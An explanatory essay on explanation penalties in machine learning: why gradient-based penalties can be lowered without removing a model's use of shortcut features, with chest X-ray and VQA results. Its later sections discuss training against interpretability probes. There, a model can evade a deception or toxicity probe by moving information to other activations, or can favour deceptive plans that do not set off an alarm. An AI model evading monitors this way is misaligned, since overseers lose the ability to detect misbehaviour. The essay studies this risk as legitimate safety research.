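An explanation penalty reduces a heatmap to a single number, and training lowers that number through whatever change to the weights is easiest. The penalty is meant to make the model stop using the marked feature, but several other changes lower the penalty just as well and leave the model dependent on the feature.

### A zero gradient at every training case

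Suppose a model's output depends on one irrelevant feature $t$ through

$$f(t) = 3t^2 - 2t^3$$

and $t$ is either 0 or 1 in every training case, like the absence or presence of a hospital's tag on an X-ray. The derivative is $6t(1-t)$, which is zero at both values. The gradient penalty is therefore zero for the whole training set, although adding the tag raises the output from 0 to 1. All of the slope lies between the two values, where there are no data.

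Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, found the same effect in a trained network. They gave a three-layer network two features and penalized its gradient with respect to the second. At the training points, the boundary between the classes ran almost parallel to the second feature's axis, as the penalty requires, but it curved between those points. It straightened only when they added a strong penalty on the weights, which makes the whole function smoother.

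Smoothness helps because it limits how much the output can change between points where the slope is zero. If the slope is zero at $t=0$ and $t=1$, and it changes by at most $M$ per unit of $t$, the output can't change by more than $M/4$ between them. For the function above, $M$ is 6, so the limit is 1.5. Guaranteeing a change of at most 0.1 would require an $M$ of 0.4. But a general weight penalty also smooths the response to the features that matter, which can reduce accuracy. Similarly, Heo and colleagues prove that in Gaussian process regression, the irrelevant feature keeps an effect even when the slope is zero at every training case, and that this effect shrinks only if the fitted functions become smoother overall.

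Integrated gradients, a path-based attribution method, handle this example by averaging the slope from $t=0$ to $t=1$, which assigns $t$ the full change of 1. However, they measure only the difference between the endpoints. The function $16t^2(1-t)^2$ has zero slope and zero output at both endpoints, so $t$ gets an attribution of zero even though the output reaches 1 at $t=0.5$. This is harmless if $t$ is a tag, because an X-ray either has the tag or doesn't, but it matters if $t$ is the brightness of the picture. The one-draw penalty of Erion and colleagues would detect the bump, because it doesn't let rises and falls cancel.

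An engineer can also take held-out cases, switch $t$ from 0 to 1 and run the model again. This finds the change of 1 without any gradient, but it covers only the values the engineer tries.

### A copy of the marked feature

Now suppose that a feature $x_3$ equals $x_2$ in every training case, and that only $x_2$ is marked as irrelevant. The models $z = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ and $z = 2x_1 + 3x_3$ give the same output for every training case, so they have the same ordinary loss. The squared derivative for $x_2$ is 9 in the first model and 0 in the second. Training therefore moves the weight to $x_3$, and the model relies on the same information as before. In an X-ray, $x_2$ might be the hospital's tag and $x_3$ the contrast typical of its scanner.

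Intervening on $x_2$ alone doesn't reveal the problem. If the engineer blanks the tag in held-out X-rays, the prediction stays the same, so the model appears to ignore the hospital.

Marking the whole group, $x_2$ and $x_3$ together, is only a partial remedy, because the usual penalty sums squared derivatives and so shrinks when the model spreads a dependence over many features. The penalty is 9 for a weight of 3 on one feature, 4.5 for two weights of 1.5, and only 0.09 for a hundred weights of 0.03, although in each case the output rises by 3 when all the weighted features rise by 1. Squaring the *sum* of the group's derivatives would give 9 in each case, but derivatives of opposite sign could then cancel.

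Heo and colleagues found the same weakness in a method that uses no gradient penalty but adds random noise to the irrelevant features during training, so that the model learns not to rely on them. In their example, $D$ irrelevant features all equal the target, and one relevant feature equals the target plus an error of variance $1/K$. The fitted linear model gives the relevant feature a weight of $K/(K+D)$. With $K=10$, this weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature and 0.10 with ninety, because independent noise on ninety features mostly averages out. Adding the same random number to all of them would prevent the averaging, but the engineer would need to know which features belong together.

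Data in which the shortcut and the label are unrelated, such as X-rays from a hospital where the scanner doesn't predict the diagnosis, expose every copy of the shortcut without anyone having to list them. But engineers often use an explanation penalty because they lack such data.

### Smaller scores, same classes

Dividing all of a model's class scores by ten divides their gradients by ten and their squared gradients by a hundred. The highest score stays the highest, so the predicted class doesn't change for any input, and the irrelevant feature influences the prediction as much as before.

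Shrinking the weights can reduce penalties on log-probabilities even more. For the model $z = 2x_1 - x_2$ at the input $(3,1)$, the logit is 5 and Ross and colleagues' penalty for $x_2$ is 0.97. Dividing both weights by 10 lowers the logit to 0.5 and the penalty to about 0.0006, some 1,600 times smaller. The ordinary loss limits this shrinkage, because it rises from 0.007 to 0.47 when the label is positive. A strong penalty can still make some shrinkage worthwhile, and this will not show up in the accuracy. Heo and colleagues report that penalties on unnormalised importance scores smooth the whole model, because lowering all the scores also lowers those of the irrelevant features.

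One remedy is to penalize the irrelevant features' *share* of the squared gradient. For $z = 2x_1 - x_2$, the share of $x_2$ is 0.2 both before and after the division. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) similarly scales each explanation to unit length before penalizing it. But a model can lower the share by responding more strongly to the other features. For $z = 20x_1 - x_2$, the share of $x_2$ is only 0.0025, although $x_2$ affects the logit as much as before. The share is also undefined where the whole gradient is zero.

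Dividing the scores does not affect an intervention that counts changed labels. The engineer replaces $x_2$ in each held-out case with its value from another case and records how often the chosen class changes. This count misses changes in probability that leave the chosen class the same, which matter if a hospital uses the probabilities to decide whom to treat first.

### A search that misses the peak

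A penalty based on activation maximization depends on an inner search for the highest response. Suppose the response has a peak of 2 near the starting point and a peak of 5 further away, with a dip in between. The search finds the nearer peak, and training lowers it to 0.1. The reported maximum falls by 95%, but the true maximum is still 5.

Searching from more starting points helps, but a search gives only a lower bound on the maximum. Interval bound propagation, one of the methods Heo and colleagues use, gives an upper bound. It passes a range of inputs through the network and computes the lowest and highest values each unit could take. In the small ReLU network at $(2, 0.5)$, letting $x_1$ range from 0 to 2 puts the sum $1-x_1$ between −1 and 1, the unit $h_1$ between 0 and 1, and the score between 0.5 and 3.5. This is the exact range, and it includes the drop of 3 that a gradient search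 from $x_1=2$ can't find.

The bounds are often much too wide, because the method treats units as if they could vary independently. If two units both compute $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and the score is their difference, the score is always 0, but for $x$ between 0 and 1 the method computes bounds of −1 and 1. The excess width grows with depth, and Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for networks with fewer than four layers. For larger networks they use a gradient search, which has no guarantee. Both methods cover only the range of changes the engineer specifies.

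Robust training and gradient penalties also partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining them, which cut error rates by 20% to 90% relative to the best earlier method on one synthetic and three real data sets.

### Chest X-rays with better maps and worse predictions

The examples so far show what can happen. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, measured how often correcting a network's saliency maps goes together with better predictions when a shortcut stops working. They used 18-layer residual networks and pictures with masks showing where the relevant information lies, and trained ten networks for each combination of method and data set. They compared ordinary training with five alternatives:

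- *RRR* is the penalty of Ross and colleagues, applied outside the mask.
- *GradMask* penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask.
- *ActDiff* penalizes the distance between the network's late activations for a picture and those for a copy in which the pixels outside the mask are shuffled.
- *Adversarial* has the same aim as ActDiff, but uses a second network that tries to tell the two sets of activations apart.
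- *Masked* simply trains on the shuffled copies.

In a synthetic data set, networks had to distinguish pictures with one cross from pictures with two. A box in one of the bottom corners indicated the right answer in the 500 training pictures and the wrong answer in the test pictures. Ordinary networks relied completely on the box and had an area under the curve of 0, meaning that they ranked every pair of test pictures from different classes in the wrong order. The penalties shifted the maps' emphasis away from the box and improved the predictions, but training with the two gradient penalties was unstable and never reached the best performance.

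The group then built two data sets from real X-rays. The first task was to detect an enlarged heart in pictures from a Spanish and an American collection. In the 5,542 training pictures, 90% of the ill patients came from the Spanish collection, while in the test pictures 90% came from the American one. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the picture, because networks trained on such mixtures often respond to the shoulder. The second task was to detect pneumonia, and it had 2,696 training pictures. The shortcut was the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the patient, and the masks were boxes that experts had drawn around the affected areas.

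To score a map, Viviano and colleagues selected as many of its brightest pixels as the mask contains. They divided the area that these pixels share with the mask by the area that the two cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. The table gives this overlap for the input gradient, along with the area under the curve (AUC) on the test pictures:

| Training | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
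|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

For enlarged hearts, GradMask and ActDiff improved both the maps and the predictions, but the best average predictions came from Masked, which did not improve the maps. For pneumonia, ActDiff gave the best average predictions, with a slightly lower overlap than ordinary training. GradMask gave the best maps, but its predictions were no better than guessing. Across all the individual networks, better maps went with better predictions on the synthetic data but not on the X-rays. When the group removed the link between collection and disease, GradMask still raised the overlap from 0.48 to 0.55, but the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94.

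Viviano and colleagues doubt that saliency maps can diagnose an overfitted model. Their results support this doubt for the measure of overlap they used, but are weaker evidence against penalties than they seem. An AUC of 0.20 means the network usually ranked healthy patients above ill ones, because it followed the direction of the X-rays. GradMask raised the AUC to 0.49, so it apparently removed much of the shortcut's influence without getting the network to recognise pneumonia. RRR hardly changed the maps, so its results can't show whether changing them helps. Viviano and colleagues tried penalty strengths only up to 10, whereas Ross and colleagues usually used 1,000, although the two scales may differ.

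The most likely reason for the mismatch is that these shortcuts have no fixed location in the image. The direction of the X-rays changes the appearance of the whole chest, including the area inside the mask, so a network can rely only on that area and still use the shortcut. This is the same problem as the copied feature, except that the copy is inside the region the expert marked as relevant. Explanation penalties have succeeded mostly with shortcuts that a mask could separate from the relevant region, such as the grey squares in Decoy MNIST, the coloured patches beside skin lesions, and Viviano and colleagues' synthetic box.

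The experiment was easier than real use in one respect, because the group chose the penalty strengths using validation pictures in which the shortcut was reversed, just as it was in the test pictures. Someone without such pictures would probably choose worse settings. The group also cautions that its samples were small, the shifts between its training and test data were large, and all its real data were medical.

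### Better reasons or general regularization

When a penalty improves predictions on altered data, the improvement may not come from the features that people marked. Any penalty on gradients also makes a model smoother and harder to fit closely to its training data, which alone can improve its predictions.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this on networks that answer questions about pictures. They used a data set in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing, so a network that has merely learned which answers are frequent does badly. Two earlier methods, HINT and SCR, used people's annotations to make the answer's gradient larger for relevant regions of the picture than for others. Shrestha and colleagues reran both methods with the annotations inverted, so that the irrelevant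 regions counted as relevant, and with random numbers in place of annotations. The test accuracies were:

| Regions treated as relevant | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Those that people marked | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Those that people did not mark | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random regions, changed in every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Ordinary training gave 40.1% accuracy. The methods improved on this by eight or nine points, but the improvement did not depend on the annotations. Training accuracy fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. On a related data set in which the common answers stay the same, the methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to between 59.1% and 61.5%. Shrestha and colleagues infer that both methods work by making the network forget which answers are frequent. To check this, they trained a network with a penalty that pushes the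 scores of all answers towards zero. The network reached 48.9% when they applied the penalty to a fixed 1% of the training data.

The annotations did affect the gradients somewhat. With them, the region that most influenced a correct answer was more often one of the three most relevant, but still for only 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR. In a roundup of research on such methods, Quintin Pope guesses that random annotations help because they limit the overall size of the gradient and so make the model smoother. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017) reports a similar surprise with a method that hides parts of training pictures. The method first targeted the features with the highest activations, but hiding random squares worked equally well.

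Ying and colleagues designed VisFIS partly in response to work by Shrestha's group. Their loss trains a network to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to be uncertain when it sees only unimportant ones, to have small gradients on unimportant regions, and to have gradients that line up with people's annotations. On one data set, it raised accuracy when answer frequencies changed by up to 4.7 points over the best earlier method, and random annotations did not produce this improvement. This is good evidence that a network can learn from the annotations themselves, but weaker evidence for gradient penalties, because two of the four loss terms train on altered pictures and need no gradient explanation.

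In individual cases, agreement between a model's explanation and the human one was associated with a correct answer only when the explanation was also faithful, meaning that it matched how the model behaved when parts of the picture were replaced. Making an unfaithful explanation look more human changes little besides the explanation itself. More surprisingly, ordinary test accuracy alone predicted how well a model would do under changed answer frequencies just as well as test accuracy combined with several measures of whether the model was "right for the right reasons".

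But smoothing can't explain every success. When Ross and colleagues marked the corners of their small colour pictures as irrelevant, the network learned the top-row rule instead of the corner rule. A general preference for smoother functions can't account for this, because it doesn't depend on which pixels someone marks. The simplest way to separate the effect of smoothing from the effect of the annotations is to train a comparison model with random annotations, as Shrestha's group did.

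### Training on signals from inside a model

Researchers concerned about how advanced AI systems behave took an early interest in gradient explanations. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues discuss how a person could oversee a system whose faults are hard to spot, such as a novel-writing program that might disguise plagiarism. They list work by Simonyan and colleagues and by Baehrens and colleagues among the tools that could help an overseer examine the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself. They add that earlier research had not addressed highly capable systems that might manipulate or get around their overseers.

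Using explanations to train a model is more controversial than using them to inspect one, as that proposal does, especially when the training signal comes from a probe that uses a language model's activations to detect, for example, deception. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2022 that such training partly selects for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect, writing that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden technique". He argues that developers should train only on a model's outputs, because training on the detector teaches the model to evade it, and developers need the detector to find out when the model misbehaves.

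The copied feature shows how this could happen without the model intending it. Suppose a probe reads the activation $h_1$, and later layers use $h_1$ to produce a deceptive answer. If training moves the same information to $h_2$ and the later layers read $h_2$ instead, the probe's score falls to zero and the answer stays the same. This switch is easier than one between input features, because the layers before a probe can write the information almost anywhere. Training can't move a hospital's tag to other pixels, so a network can replace the tag only with something else in the picture that carries the same information.

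*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) accepts the objection for straightforward training of language models, unless interpretability tools become so good that no problematic thought can escape them. Byrnes defends a different arrangement, modelled on the human brain. People can feel distress merely because they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain apparently reads beliefs and turns them into a reward signal. Byrnes holds that this signal changes a person's desires, while beliefs change through a separate process that improves predictions. The signal therefore puts no direct pressure on the beliefs that produced it to become unreadable.

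In a correction a few days later, Byrnes conceded that this separation leaves a gap. If the system has two deceptive plans, one that sets off the alarm and one that doesn't, the reward will reinforce the one that doesn't. It can also reinforce partial steps towards such a plan. He still considers the arrangement less obviously doomed, because the reward can't rewrite the beliefs directly. In an ordinary language model, though, the same training updates everything. A commenter suggested updating only the weights responsible for desires, but acknowledged that such weights may not exist.

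*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues for using such tools in training now. It acknowledges that some methods fail. If a developer tries to block a concept that the data teach by removing one direction from each weight update, the model eventually finds another way to represent the concept. Goodfire's principle is therefore to avoid "fighting backprop" and to choose among the things a model could learn from an example without opposing what the data require. For instance, a model trained on pirate-style solutions to arithmetic problems should learn the arithmetic and not the pirate talk.

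Its main example is a probe that detects hallucinations, or invented facts, and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. The probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the model. Goodfire reports that training with this reward reduced hallucinations over billions of tokens, and that the probe could still detect them in the trained model. The frozen copy prevents the escape from $h_1$ to $h_2$, because rearranging the trained model's activations doesn't change the copy's. The trained model can affect the reward only through the text it writes. It could still learn to write false statements that the probe misses when it reads the frozen copy, and the essay gives no error rates that would show how often this happens.

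Goodfire also proposes using fast interpretability tools to guide training and a separate set of slower, more thorough ones to test the finished model. Goodfire admits that this is hypothetical, and that tools based on the same assumptions about how models represent information could fail together.

### An experiment with toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested what happens to probes after training a model on them. They used a version of Gemma-3-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, that had no safety training. The model replied to toxic internet comments. Each probe was a linear classifier on one layer's activations, averaged over the reply. It had learned from 500 replies that a separate text classifier had labelled.

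In one of Wehner and Fritz's designs, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and a probe picked the least and the most toxic. Training then made the model more likely to write the least toxic reply than the most toxic one. For comparison, they also had the text classifier choose the pairs. In the other design, they trained the model to predict toxic comments and added the probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss, so the derivative passed through the probe into the model's weights. This second design could help a model learn from unfiltered data without picking up its tone.

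Afterwards they measured how well three kinds of probe could still tell toxic replies from others: those used in training, others trained at the start but held out, and new ones trained on the final model. The areas under the curve were:

| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.87 | 0.77 |
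| Preferences, one probe | 14% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Preferences, ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Toxic comments, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Toxic comments, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Before training, the model gave toxic replies in 22% to 23% of cases. Training on preferences lowered that rate and left the probes accurate, the opposite of what the objection predicts. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training kept toxicity readable because the model had to distinguish replies by their probe scores. That explanation is doubtful, since the probe only labelled the pairs in advance. During training the model received two texts but no probe score, just as it did when the text classifier chose the pairs. Like Goodfire's frozen copy, this design did not reward the model for rearranging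 its activations.

The penalty tests the objection more directly, because it let the model lower the loss by changing its activations. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, but new ones did about as well as before. Wehner and Fritz suspect that training lowered the probe's scores for toxic and harmless replies alike while keeping their order, as dividing every score by ten would. The penalty also had little of its intended effect, since the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies in a test of 100, well within chance.

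Each result comes from a single training run, and the group describes its measurements as noisy. Toxicity is also visible in the text, so nobody needs a probe to find it. Deception is a harder case because a truthful-looking answer may hide what the probe is meant to detect. The group also can't tell whether preference training removed the toxic processing or only made the replies politer.

### A test bed for imperfect signals

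Pope argues that saliency-guided training is worth studying even if heatmaps are too crude to supervise an advanced system. It takes little enough compute to run throughout training, whereas he thought more detailed analyses of a network's internal computations would take too much. Its explanations are also imperfect in ways that researchers can measure, and future tools will probably be imperfect too. He also suggests training models to conform to their saliency method, for example by making them insensitive to features with low saliency, as saliency-guided training does.

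He proposes reversing the usual penalty to test a saliency method. Researchers would take a data set in which they can mark *every* useful feature, then penalize the model for the importance the method assigns to those features until almost none remains. If the model is still accurate, it must be using the features in a way that the method misses. A method that measures only the size of the gradient could fail this test because of scaling alone, since dividing all the model's scores by a thousand divides the squared gradient by a million without changing any predicted labels.

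Ross and colleagues came close to running this test on their small colour pictures. After they penalized both rules, the next network did no better than chance, so it had found no way around the penalty. But those pictures had only two rules to find. For ordinary photographs, nobody can list every feature that helps predict the label, so researchers would have to run the test on artificial data.
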